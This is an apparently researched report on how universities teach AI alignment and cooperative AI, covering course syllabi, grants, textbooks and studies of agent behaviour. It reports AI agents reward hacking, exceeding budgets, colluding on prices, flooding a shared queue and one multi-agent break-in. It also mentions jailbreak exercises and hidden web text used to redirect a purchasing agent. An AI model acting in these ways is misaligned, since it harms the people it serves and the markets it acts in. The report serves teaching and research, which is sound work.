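# University Teaching in AI Alignment and Cooperative AI: What Exists and What It Should Cover

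## What are AI alignment and cooperative AI, and who needs to be taught them?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers, users or society intend. Cooperative AI is research on how AI systems can help each other and people reach outcomes that are better for all when their interests partly conflict. To illustrate the difference, imagine a hospital that uses an AI agent to buy examination gloves. The agent is a program that places orders and sends messages with little supervision. Such programs are usually built on large language models like those behind chatbots.

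### Alignment: an agent with the wrong target

The hospital's programmers have to define success for the agent, and they define it as a low price per glove. The agent gets the lowest price on the market by buying a container of gloves that are all one size and expire in six weeks. It scores very well, but the hospital wanted gloves that would fit its nurses next month, and price was only a stand-in for that.

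Researchers call this reward hacking. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), a long survey of the field, traces it to proxies that are easy to measure and optimise but capture only part of what people want. The survey also describes goal misgeneralisation, which can happen even when the score captures everything people want. In CoinRun, a simple video game, agents were trained to collect a coin that always lay at the end of the level. When testers moved the coin, the agents often ran to the end anyway. The glove buyer could go wrong in the same way if the best supplier always came first on its training lists and it learned to pick the first name.

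Milder versions occur in practice. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate over real products, and some buyers exceeded the budget they were told to keep to or paid more than the retail price. Those models are now old, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer agents to trade the belongings of 69 of the AI company's employees, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. That mistake may reflect a lack of information more than a wrong aim, since the agents knew their owners only from interviews of under ten minutes.

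The meaning of "intend" is not settled. Ji and colleagues concede that alignment has no universally accepted definition. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) lists five possible targets for alignment, taken from the philosopher Iason Gabriel: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. The hospital's instruction might be "get the cheapest gloves", while its intention is to keep the ward stocked. Its long-term interest may lie in having a second supplier, which nobody has thought to ask for. An agent can satisfy one of these and fail another. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) note in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a "thin" sense of alignment has become dominant, in which the agent acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it serves. Some writers still use a "thick" sense, in which what the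 system does must also be good.

Großmann warns that a bad outcome alone does not prove misalignment, which matters for anyone who marks coursework. If the supplier's warehouse burns down, the ward runs short, but the agent may have done nothing wrong. Students have to define the target before they look at the result. Otherwise every failure counts as "misalignment", and the term doesn't help explain what went wrong.

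### Cooperation: two faithful agents and a bad result

Suppose the programmers repair the agent, so that it now wants exactly what the hospital wants. A second hospital has an equally faithful agent, and both buy from a supplier with 200 boxes for the month. Each hospital needs 100. A box costs $10, but the supplier charges $11 when orders exceed stock, and then divides the boxes in proportion to the orders. Each agent can order 100 boxes or 200 (figures rounded):

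| | Second agent orders 100 | Second agent orders 200 |
|---|---|---|
| **First agent orders 100** | Each hospital gets 100 boxes for $1,000 | First gets 67 for $733, second gets 133 for $1,467 |
| **First agent orders 200** | First gets 133 for $1,467, second gets 67 for $733 | Each hospital gets 100 boxes for $1,100 |

If each hospital values a spare box at $20, and a box it needs at more than that, ordering 200 is better for it whatever the other agent does. So both agents order 200. Neither agent has made a mistake or failed its owner, but each hospital receives the 100 boxes it would have received anyway and pays $100 more for them.

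Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It is one case of a mixed-motive setting, in which the parties' interests partly agree (both hospitals want a low price) and partly conflict (each wants the spare boxes). A promise to order 100 would help both if each agent could trust the other's promise or the supplier capped orders. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), the paper that proposed the field under that name, lists the abilities such a solution draws on: understanding the other party, communicating, making commitments and building institutions. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) sets the narrower goal of developing learning systems that achieve high joint welfare in social dilemmas. It also suggests that the earlier neglect arose partly because researchers find purely competitive games easier to score, although most real interactions are mixed-motive.

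More cooperation is not always better. Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into conflict, miscoordination and collusion. The glove hoarding is conflict, because the agents have different goals. If two agents of the same hospital each assumed the other had ordered gloves, that would be miscoordination, a failure despite a shared goal. If the selling agents of several glove makers quietly kept prices up, that would be collusion, which is cooperation where society wants competition.

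Experiments with current models have produced results of this kind. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) had buying and selling agents bargain over supply contracts and compared them with a theoretical benchmark of fully rational bargainers. The agents closed a deal in 98 to 99 per cent of cases, but took about three rounds, compared with one to one and a half for the benchmark. After accounting for value lost to delay, the two sides together kept about 66 per cent of the available value, compared with 93 to 100 per cent for the benchmark. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents that shared a job queue, had no other way to coordinate, and flooded it with requests. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. In a pricing game, competing sellers with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round.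 Without the channel, they still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

The record is mixed, though. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market, agents for buyers and sellers reached reasonable results for consumers when search worked well, although giving the agents more options made the results worse. Newer models may also be getting better at settling disputes. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. Most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled, while 98 per cent of runs with the newer Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Anthropic nevertheless concludes that coordination does not follow from intelligence or from the alignment of each agent.

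The strict claim that aligned agents can still do badly together rests on reasoning like the table above. Großmann reviews several 2026 studies of groups of agents and points out that none established that the agents were perfectly aligned to begin with. These include work in which Anthropic found that teams of agents reached more effective but less ethical solutions than a single agent. The experiments support the weaker but more practical claim that present safety training does not reliably prevent bad group behaviour.

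### Safety, ethics and the disputed borders

AI safety is the wider field of preventing harm from AI, and it includes alignment, misuse, robustness, security and governance. For example, a fraudster might hide text on a web page to make the glove agent pay into the wrong account. This is a safety problem, but it has little to do with the target the hospital chose for the agent. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to the field. That would include work on bias and privacy, which many safety researchers treat as marginal.

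AI ethics studies which values AI systems should serve, how their benefits and harms fall on different people, and who is accountable for them. An ethicist looking at the two hospitals might ask about the small clinic that gets no gloves. Roytburg and Miller (2025) write in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. They sorted 6,442 conference papers by vocabulary and found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. The two fields may be less separate than that figure implies, since about half of authors with two or more papers had used terms from both vocabularies. Still, a course taught by someone from one field will probably lean towards that field.

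Some safety engineers argue that alignment should not count as part of safety. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that alignment concerns whether a system meets its intent, which is a matter of requirements, and that engineers have never taken a met requirement as proof of safety. This is a sound objection to equating "aligned" with "safe", which Hammond and colleagues also refuse to do. It is a weaker reason to exclude alignment from AI safety, because a system with the wrong aims is one source of harm. This report treats alignment as part of AI safety without assuming that an aligned system is safe.

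Researchers also disagree about where cooperative AI belongs. Ji and colleagues treat it as part of alignment, alongside fairness and machine ethics, whereas Hammond and colleagues introduce it to address problems that alignment alone doesn't solve. The classification depends largely on how many agents there are. If the two hospitals shared a single agent, their conflict would become an alignment problem with two principals.

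### Terms for talking about teaching

A curriculum is a planned sequence of topics, activities and assessments for one course or a whole degree. A learning outcome states what a student can do after the teaching, in terms an examiner can test. For example, *What is Cooperative AI?*, the opening unit of an online course from the charity Cooperative AI Foundation, states that students should be able to explain why alignment may not be enough to keep AI systems safe in a multi-agent setting. A teacher could test this by giving students the glove table and asking which agent is at fault. "Understands alignment" is not a usable outcome because an examiner can't observe understanding directly.

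Prerequisites are what students must know before they start a course, and they solve the problem of uneven preparation. *Beyond Prompting* (2026) describes this problem in a seven-week AI safety course that Phan, Kamioka and Nguyen taught to 35 students of mixed backgrounds at a Japanese university. They left out programming so that everyone could follow, but a minority who knew little machine learning still found it hard to contribute before the third or fourth week, while other students asked for code. The course was an elective, which students may choose, rather than a core course, which the degree requires of everyone.

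In a replication assignment, students reproduce a published result and then vary one of its conditions. The flooded job queue experiment would suit this well. Anthropic suggests that a shared forum might let agents agree on rules for using the queue, so a class could rerun the experiment with and without a forum. Accreditation, in which an outside body confirms that a degree meets published criteria, gives departments a reason to make a subject core.

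### Four groups of learners

aiX Weekly's *AI in Higher Education* (2026) separates three ways of adding AI to the curriculum: teaching with AI, teaching how to use AI, and teaching about AI as an object of study. Alignment and cooperative AI belong to the third. This report proposes dividing the people who need to learn these subjects into four groups, which need different amounts of teaching.

Students in every degree will soon delegate purchases and bookings to agents, if they do not already. Universities have begun to offer courses for them. The University of Minnesota (2026) announced two "AI for All" courses for every major from autumn 2026, and the University of Pittsburgh's *AI Literacy Happens At SCI* presents a new course as preparation for informed citizenship. These students do not need to code, but they should be able to spot a stand-in target like price per glove and say what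 else the agent needs to be told. They should also be wary of treating their own satisfaction with a deal as evidence that it was good. In Project Deal, the same item sold for $3.64 more on average when a stronger model sold it, yet participants rated the fairness of deals by the strong and the weak model almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale.

Computing undergraduates will write the score and connect the agent to systems that other agents use. They need practice specifying a goal, writing the test that would have caught the expired gloves, and running several copies of an agent together before release. Part of this fits into existing courses. *AI Impacts on Post-Secondary Tech Education* (Grosz, 2026) gives the example of a class on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) that discusses the consequences of choosing a particular reward for a ride-share app.

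Graduate researchers need more than awareness of the problems. They need to know enough reinforcement learning and game theory to design experiments, and they need to be sceptical enough to judge other people's work. For example, when they read a paper on aligned agents that form a misaligned group, they should check whether anyone measured the alignment of the individual agents. One course at this level is *CS 690S* (Niekum, 2026), a three-credit course at the University of Massachusetts that concentrates on machine-learning methods for aligning agents' objectives and behaviour with human values.

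Working engineers and officials make decisions about systems already in use, and few can spare a semester; Minnesota is adding a summer short course for professionals. An engineer at the hospital needs hazard analysis, which means searching systematically for ways a system could cause harm before any harm occurs. An official needs to judge a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) offers organisations tools for finding and analysing such risks, but for settings where someone controls every agent, and nobody controls both glove buyers. Officials may therefore need the cooperative half of the subject more than any single hospital's engineers do, because a remedy such as a cap on orders has to come from outside the hospitals.

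### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

AI agents now act on real systems, often in groups. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, published in August 2026, Anderson counts three prominent incidents within a year that involved several agents, including a break-in at another company. Anderson also finds hardly any multi-agent tests in the safety documents that developers publish with new models. People who could write such tests are in demand. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all advertised for expertise in multi-agent systems.

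Much of the knowledge developed outside degree courses. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Several of the experiments above came from Anthropic, which tested its own models. Academics were always involved too, and the report by Hammond and colleagues, which a charity organised, has co-authors from Oxford, Harvard and Carnegie Mellon. Universities were slower to teach the subject than to research it, and students filled some of the gap. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), for instance, is an eight-week reading group at MIT with no homework, where small sections meet weekly with an experienced leader.

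Universities that want to catch up have to rely on experts from the companies whose systems their students will examine. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, the instructor of a Harvard course, who also works part-time on OpenAI's alignment team, acknowledges a potential conflict of interest. The instructor tries to invite a range of speakers but finds it easier to get them from OpenAI, and is not sure how well this balances out.

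## Which universities teach AI alignment, and what is in their courses?

In spring 2018, Columbia and Stanford both ran courses with "AI safety" in the title. DeChant's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Policy* (2018), at Columbia, covered how engineers might keep AI within ethical and legal limits, and AI's economic and political effects. Stanford's *CS 521* (2018) was a weekly talk series on problems such as reward hacking, verification and the safety of AI in cars. That autumn, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell offered *Safety and Control for Artificial General Intelligence* at Berkeley. Artificial general intelligence means a single system that can act competently across a broad range of domains. The Berkeley course's title is the closest of the three to what people now call alignment.

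Regular courses seem to have stayed rare for the next five years. In early 2024, the instructor of a new graduate course wrote in *About This Course* (2024) that, to the best of their knowledge, this was only the fifth time a major university had taught alignment as a regular course. All but one of the other four had started in the previous six months. That count must exclude at least two of the three courses from 2018, so it depends on what counts as an alignment course. The recent increase is consistent with other records, though. Daniel Brown's course at the University of Utah and Elad Hazan's seminar at Princeton both date from autumn 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release. In *Teaching*, Hazan says the seminar covers AI risks, alignment methods, interpretability and game-theoretic approaches. Its reading list, *AI Safety & Alignment*, included recent papers from OpenAI, DeepMind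 and Anthropic.

The instructor of the 2024 course said it was hard to teach because the field's founding ideas were scattered across the internet in forms that newcomers could not easily absorb or evaluate. Students presented papers to each other on topics that had a proper published literature, such as robustness, and the instructor lectured on the rest. The first half of the course used idealised models, such as a perfect planner, because it is possible to prove things about them. The second half covered language models.

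Teachers found each other largely by word of mouth. About two years after Hazan's seminar, someone preparing an AI safety course posted *Call for suggestions* online, and commenters pointed to Hazan, Roger Grosse at Toronto, Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford, and a newer Princeton course by Peter Henderson.

### Grants for new courses

Philanthropists paid for some of this teaching. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving, invited academics in any country to propose courses on alignment. It also funded other subjects, including pandemics, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the long-term consequences of our actions deserve significant weight. A mid-career academic could expect roughly $30,000 to $50,000 for summer salary or a teaching buyout, which releases a lecturer from other classes. Grants could also include up to $10,000 for guest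 speakers and up to 10 per cent for university overheads. Afterwards, grantees had to supply the syllabus, enrolment figures, student evaluations and half a page on how the teaching had gone. The funder hoped they would teach the course at least three times but did not require it.

The awards varied more than the guideline. Brown received $31,773 (Open Philanthropy, *University of Utah — Course on Human-AI Alignment*, 2023). Ben Levinstein at the University of Illinois received $58,141 for "Computation and Humanity's Future". Open Philanthropy said it would cover alignment and other topics in computer science and philosophy. Good Ventures' *University of Illinois — Course Development Support (Ben Levinstein)* (2022) dates that award to April 2022. A course on the philosophy of AI at the University of Washington received $15,524 from Open Philanthropy (2022).

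Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $27,555 for an undergraduate seminar on longtermism and existential risk, which is not an alignment course. Good Ventures' *Princeton University — Graduate Student Support* (2023) lists a separate award of $500,000 over four years for two of Hazan's graduate students. It paid for research, teaching and course development while the students explored moving from optimisation algorithms to alignment.

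Of the 17 past grants that Coefficient Giving lists, eight went to courses on effective altruism or longtermism and only about five to courses on AI. Critch and Russell's course appears on a separate list of courses that the funder did not pay for but would have liked to. The programme therefore can't be credited with creating alignment teaching. The money did not obviously dictate content either. The funder wanted alignment courses to discuss the risks, "especially potential existential risks", but Brown gave that subject a single session.

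The programme has closed for the foreseeable future. Universities can still apply to the funder's broader call for projects that prepare people to deal with risks from advanced AI. According to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026), a notice to the university's science faculty, this call accepts proposals for online and in-person courses, and grants average around $300,000.

### Courses on machine-learning methods

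Some of the most technical courses treat alignment as a problem of using people's actions and words to learn what they want. At the University of Massachusetts, Niekum spent the first 16 of 23 topic sessions in spring 2026 on versions of this problem. Students began with behavioural cloning, in which a program learns to copy recorded human decisions. A glove-buying agent could train this way on ten years of a good buyer's orders, but those orders would offer little guidance in a shortage the buyer had never faced.

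The next step, inverse reinforcement learning, is to infer the buyer's aim from the orders. This is difficult because many aims fit the same behaviour. A buyer who always used one supplier may have cared about price, fast delivery or an old friendship. Niekum taught two standard methods for handling this ambiguity, in separate sessions. The Bayesian method gives every candidate aim a probability and updates it according to how well that aim predicts each new order. The maximum-entropy method looks for an aim under which the observed orders are likely, assuming that the probability of a choice rises exponentially with its reward. Under that assumption, people usually choose well but sometimes make mistakes, so one odd order does not rule out an aim.

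The next three weeks of classes covered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and related methods. RLHF trains a model using a reward learned from people's comparisons of answers. The remaining sessions dealt with risks, attacks, deception, and ways to inspect or supervise a model.

Niekum sets no formal prerequisites but strongly recommends graduate-level machine learning and strong programming. Five Colleges' *Computer Science 690S* (2026), the catalogue entry for autumn 2026, restricts the course to graduate computer science students. The final project counts for 40 per cent of the grade and must contain a new idea and results amounting to about half a conference paper. Homework, quizzes and written critiques count for 20 per cent each. For each reading, students have to name a strength and a weakness, say how it differs from earlier work, pose a question for the class and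 suggest a follow-up. They may use generative AI for everything except the in-class quizzes, so 80 per cent of the grade can come from work done with AI, and only the quizzes test what students know without it.

Brown's course at Utah, *CS 6960 Human-AI Alignment*, covered much of the same ground with more attention to robots. Students did homework on behavioural cloning, Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF. Six later sessions covered shared control between people and machines, interfaces that calibrate themselves to their users, and how a person can best teach a machine. A student might read about a prosthetic arm that its wearer trains, or a robot arm that predicts where its operator is trying to move it. Brown split the project into stages, which gives beginners time to change an impossible project. A one-paragraph pitch was due in mid-October, a proposal and literature review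 three weeks later, and a report in December.

### Broad introductions

Stanford's CS120 requires less preparation. The autumn 2024 version offered an optional recap of machine learning in the first week and a guide to reading research papers (Stanford, 2024). It then covered reward functions and human preferences, followed by data, attacks and interpretability, which is the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. It ended with scalable oversight, or how people can supervise systems whose work they cannot fully check. Guest lecturers covered ethics, the validation of AI systems and technical governance. One session was on the problems with anthropomorphising AI, a topic few of the more specialised courses list.

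Students took weekly quizzes, and a final project counted for a third of the grade. The project could be an experiment, a literature review or a set of policy recommendations, so students with different backgrounds could take part. A tenth of the grade depended on how well students reviewed two classmates' work. The teachers also looked for readings by a wider range of scholars, noting that white men in rich countries had written much of the literature on existential risk.

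At Berkeley, students teach an introductory AI alignment course through the DeCal program. Phan and colleagues describe the course as a mix of readings, written reflections and two or three small coding projects. It is probably the easiest model for a university to copy, since it doesn't need a professor with research experience in the field, though it needs students who know the material well enough to lead.

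More advanced courses can be both broad and technically demanding. Henderson (2025) led *COS 598A*, an advanced Princeton seminar on whether current safeguards are enough. Barak (2025) required students in Harvard's *CS 2881R* to be proficient in proofs, probability and information theory.

### Security and trustworthy AI

Other courses focus on attackers, such as a fraudster who doctors a web page, and give less attention to the agent's own aims. One is Carnegie Mellon's graduate course 15-783, *Trustworthy AI*. Phan and colleagues report that it covers models that fail when conditions change, models that leak their training data, poisoned training data, and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules.

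*DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (Wang, 2025) was a very practical course at the University of California San Diego. Students spent three weeks learning how language models, image generators and agents work. They then wrote an attack on an image classifier during class and tried to jailbreak TritonGPT, the university's own assistant. Three lectures covered watermarking, in which a generator leaves a statistical pattern in its text, for instance by slightly favouring words from a secret list, so that someone with the list can detect the pattern later.

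Wang's course covered alignment itself in part of one lecture, on what developers do to a model after its initial training. Another lecture covered existential threats, with a debate between "doomers" and "boomers" held only after students had learned how the technology works. The eight weekly homeworks, done in groups of four, counted for 40 per cent of the grade, and the project and a closed-book quiz counted for 25 per cent each.

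Penn's *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (CIS 4270/5270), which Bastani and Alur taught in spring 2026, is more mathematical. In the first seven weeks, students learned to verify formally that small changes to an input can't change a model's answer, and to measure how uncertain a model is. These are useful skills for an alignment researcher. But a student could finish a security course knowing a great deal about attacks on the glove agent without learning much about why its goal was to get the wrong gloves.

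### Theory first

This autumn the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, is running *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026), a twelve-week course taught by Yevgeny Liokumovich. The course begins from open mathematical questions, and its early weeks cover scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and training, and theories of why neural networks learn as well as they do. Students then study training methods, attacks, the geometry of a model's internal activity (for two weeks), multi-agent games, oversight and formal guarantees. The last topic before the presentations is agency, including when an agent has reason to seek power. The course has no formal prerequisites. The whole grade comes from a final project that should make a new contribution to the field. Students anywhere can join by Zoom, which is free if their university is a sponsor or affiliate and costs 500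 Canadian dollars otherwise.

Stanford has a narrower course of this kind. The notes for Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* start with reinforcement learning and move on to reward hacking, uncertainty about the reward, and learning it. One of the papers it draws on, *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, shows what the theory can offer. Suppose the glove agent is considering a bulk order and thinks it equally likely that the order will gain the hospital $300 or cost it $500. It has three options:

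- Place the order. The expected result is half of $300 minus half of $500, a loss of $100.
- Do nothing, for a result of zero.
- Propose the order and let a manager who knows the truth stop it. The manager approves only the good order, so the expected result is half of $300, or $150.

An agent that wants what the hospital wants should therefore leave the manager in charge. In general, if *u* is the unknown value of acting, deferring is worth the expected value of max(*u*, 0), which is never less than the expected value of either acting or doing nothing. But the argument for deferring depends on the agent being uncertain and the manager judging well. If the agent is sure of *u*, it gains nothing by asking, and if the manager often makes mistakes, the agent may do better to act without asking. Students can work through this without a computing budget and learn which assumptions to question.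 The proof doesn't show whether a real language model resembles the agent it describes.

### Short intensives

In October 2025 Oxford taught a five-day course, *AI Safety and Alignment* (Barez, 2025). From Monday to Thursday, students had three hours of lectures each morning and three hours of laboratory work each afternoon. On the first day they made agents in small grid worlds exploit a badly specified goal. They practised RLHF on the second day and activation patching on the third. Activation patching means copying part of a model's internal activity from one run into another and checking whether the output changes, which helps locate the part responsible for that output. The fourth day covered governance, economics and security, with a policy exercise instead of coding. Friday was for guest speakers, including Yoshua Bengio.

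Participants needed probability, optimisation, deep learning and enough Python to train a basic network. The lectures were open to every Oxford student, but Barez reserved the labs for one doctoral programme, whose students also wrote 1,500 words on an alignment failure of their choice, due the following Monday. An intensive course makes it easier to attract busy speakers and to fit the subject around an existing degree, but five days is too short for the kind of long project that counts for most in the Massachusetts and Toronto courses.

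### India, Singapore and Japan

The Indian Institute of Technology Kharagpur taught AI safety in spring 2026 with a syllabus similar to those of Californian courses. Its *Course Webpage for Spring Semester, 2026* (2026) lists RLHF, jailbreaks, interpretability, scalable oversight and watermarking. The course gives unusual weight to methods for changing a finished model, such as editing single facts, removing knowledge (unlearning) and merging two models. The grading is quite different from that of the American courses. Two exams count for 60 per cent, two programming assignments for 25 per cent and random attendance checks for 15 per cent, and there is no research project. Exams are harder to pass with an AI's help, but they give students less practice at designing an experiment than a research project would.

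In Singapore, SUTD's *51.516 Trustworthy AI* is an advanced security elective. Students use open-source attack tools in the lab and may work on problems such as fooling a biometric scanner. The course also teaches assurance, which means using testing and verification to establish that a system is good enough to rely on.

According to Phan and colleagues, AI teaching at Japanese universities leans towards ethics and literacy. The University of Tokyo's "AI and Social Justice", for example, uses case discussions and design workshops to look at hiring, policing and health care. Phan and colleagues built their own course partly because they found few Japanese classes that combined technical knowledge with systematic safety evaluation.

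### A comparison of nine offerings

Phan and colleagues compared nine offerings and rated each on technical safety practice, such as testing a model with attacks or replicating a paper. "Yes" means the practice is required and substantial, "partial" means it is limited or depends on the track, and "limited" means there is little or none.

| Offering | Level | Emphasis | Student work | Technical practice |
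|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford CS120 | Undergraduate | Technical safety | Assignments, final project | Yes |
| Princeton COS 597Q | Graduate and undergraduate | Technical alignment | Readings, presentations, final talk | Limited |
| Berkeley DeCal | Undergraduate, student-led | Introduction with light practice | Readings, 2–3 small projects | Yes |
| CMU 15-783 | Graduate | Trustworthy machine learning | Assignments and projects | Yes |
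| MIT ethics courses | Undergraduate and professional | Ethics, governance | Case discussions, essays | Limited |
| BlueDot Impact, a non-profit | Open to applicants | Alignment, governance | Group readings, mentored projects | Partial |
| University of Tokyo, AI and Social Justice | Short intensive | Ethics, social justice | Workshops, paper of 5–10 pages | Limited |
| University of Tsukuba | Master's and doctoral | Human-centred AI | Seminars, essays | Limited or varies |
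| Tokyo and Kyoto workshops | No credit | Governance, philosophy | Talks, discussion | Limited |

Phan and colleagues call their scan illustrative rather than exhaustive, so it isn't a sound basis for counting courses or ranking countries. Their ratings also need some care, because they rate Princeton "limited" while describing coding projects in the same seminar that merit a higher rating by their own definition. In those projects, students replicate or extend safety papers.

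Their main finding is that the university courses share a three-part structure. Students first learn how current models work, then study safety concepts such as robustness and alignment, and finally design tests, analyse failures and propose remedies. Wang's course in San Diego roughly follows this order, as does the Kharagpur syllabus, which opens with the transformer, the design behind most language models. The pattern fits advanced courses less well. Niekum expects students to know machine learning already and spends most of the term on ways of learning an objective. In Toronto, proofs take up much of the time that other courses spend on testing.

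### What most courses share and what they leave out

Teachers disagree about what AI should be aligned with. Henderson asks whether a system is aligned with its builder's intention, while Brown wants AI to do what "we, as humans" actually want. These can differ, as they did for the glove agent's programmers and the nurses. Niekum speaks of human values and desires but deliberately does not commit the course to one definition.

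The courses are more alike in the methods they cover. The table below compares seven courses by their session titles and published weekly descriptions, so it misses anything a teacher raised only in passing.

| Course | Learning from preferences | Interpretability | Attacks | Scalable oversight | Governance | Several AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niekum, Massachusetts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Unclear |
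| Brown, Utah | Yes | No | No | One reading | No | No |
| Stanford, CS120 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | One guest lecture | No |
| Wang, San Diego | Yes | No | Yes | No | One student talk | No |
| Barez, Oxford | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | One day | No |
| Fields Institute, Toronto | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | One week |
| IIT Kharagpur | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

All seven courses teach some form of learning from human preferences, which makes sense because developers routinely use RLHF to turn a raw language model into an assistant, and students can reproduce it on a small scale. Most of the courses cover interpretability, most cover attacks, and most cover scalable oversight. Utah's course covers the fewest of these topics, which may reflect its age and focus on robots more than any disagreement about which topics matter.

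The technical courses cover little governance, partly because some universities teach it elsewhere. Stanford has a separate course on AI governance, in which students learn to design evaluations, assess legal and institutional approaches, and study how governments responded to earlier technologies. Anka Reuel, who gave the governance lecture in CS120, is one of the course's contacts. Separate courses let specialists teach each subject, but an engineer who takes only the technical one may never learn who could impose a limit such as a cap on glove orders.

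The gap is wider for cooperative AI. Only the Toronto course devotes a week to interactions among several AI agents, covering repeated games, bargaining, commitment and collusion. That week includes open-source game theory, the study of programs that can read each other's code, which Critch was already working on before the Berkeley course. In the other courses, "cooperation" tends to mean a person working with a machine. Brown assigned a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a person and a robot share a goal that only the person knows. Niekum's session on "cooperation and corrigibility" falls between inverse reinforcement learning and RLHF, so it probably also concerns a person and a machine. The instructor of the 2024 course planned to use social choice theory to combine many people's preferences, but for a single system. This material would not prepare a student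 for problems that arise between agents, such as two faithful agents both ordering 200 boxes.

None of the seven mentions hazard analysis by name. The closest topics are Stanford's guest lectures on validation and on decisions in safety-critical applications, and Toronto's week on formal guarantees, which covers runtime monitoring. But before checking a system against a known requirement, someone has to go through the purchasing process step by step and ask what happens if the stock count is wrong or a supplier's message never arrives. The closest exercise to this is the final project in Phan and colleagues' course, in which each team had to identify the risks of a plan, the people it might harm and the tests that would reveal the problem.

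## Which textbooks and open courses can a teacher or student use?

A lecturer teaching alignment can choose from two free textbooks, a long research survey, several discussion courses and a large set of programming exercises. These train different skills, so most university courses would need more than one. A student could read all of either textbook without writing any code, while the programming exercises suit people who already know why the subject matters.

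### Two textbooks and a survey

*Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) treats safety as a problem for society as well as for machine-learning researchers. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and wrote the book as an accessible introduction for students and practitioners. The Center's online edition opens with four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, races between developers, careless organisations and AI systems that escape control. Later chapters cover machine learning, safety engineering, complex systems and governance, with some material on cooperative AI.

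This is the best starting point for a lecturer who wants to teach hazard analysis because of its attention to safety engineering. An older open course may also help. Its section on hazard analysis applies general lessons from other industries to AI and includes a written assignment, according to *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*.

*AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024) goes further into the technical problems. The book, from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), has more than 600 pages. Four chapters cover capabilities, risks, strategies and governance. Five more cover evaluations, specification (including reward hacking), generalisation (including goal misgeneralisation), scalable oversight and interpretability.

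*AI Safety Atlas*, the Atlas team's 2025 funding appeal on Manifund, compares the Atlas with Hendrycks's textbook. It notes that Hendrycks fits evaluations, monitoring and interpretability into a single subsection, but credits his book with a good foundation in systems thinking. By then, two French universities, ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, had built courses around the Atlas for about 100 students a year.

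Both books are free online, on different terms. Hendrycks released the open-access edition under a Creative Commons licence that allows non-commercial copying but no altered versions, so a lecturer can give it to a class but can't circulate a translation. The Atlas is open source, and CeSIA publishes guides for leading discussions of it.

For graduate students, the survey by Ji and colleagues works better as a reference than as a textbook. They divide the field into forward alignment, which is training a system to be aligned, and backward alignment, which is gathering evidence about whether the training worked and governing the system accordingly. Retraining the glove agent to account for sizes and expiry dates would be forward alignment, and testing it on a simulated shortage before release would be backward alignment.

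Ji and colleagues call their survey beginner-friendly and run a companion website with tutorials. But they explain reward hacking in terms of Markov reward processes and pack their paragraphs with citations, so most beginners would need help. The survey also needs checking against newer work. The February 2024 version presents Superalignment, OpenAI's plan to build an automated alignment researcher, as a potential solution, but OpenAI dissolved the team behind it three months later.

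### Courses built around discussion

In a facilitated course, which is usually not part of a degree, small groups discuss set readings each week with a trained leader. BlueDot Impact, a non-profit based in London, runs several for free. Its *Technical AI Safety* course takes 30 hours over six days or six weeks. For each unit, participants read and write for two to three hours, then meet about eight others online for a two-hour discussion. They need to know roughly how developers train language models, which BlueDot teaches in a separate two-hour course.

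BlueDot Impact's *Unit 1* outlines a course that starts with training safer models, then covers detecting danger, looking inside models and limiting the harm they could do. In the unit on detection, participants can spend an hour on how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta tests for safety. The course moves quickly. *Unit 2* lists 15 minutes of material on RLHF and its limits, whereas Niekum's students in Massachusetts spend three weeks of classes on RLHF and related methods.

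People without a technical background can start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, a 25-hour course on where AI is heading and what might go wrong. Those who can code can go on to a 30-hour project with weekly mentoring, though BlueDot Impact recommends taking the technical course first.

BlueDot Impact (2026) lets other groups run their own versions of its courses. These groups may adapt the reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents as long as they credit BlueDot and don't present the result as a BlueDot course. Many of the linked readings belong to other people, so copying or translating those may need separate permission. BlueDot also asks institutions that want to run a course internally to get in touch, so a lecturer should probably do that before building a module from these materials.

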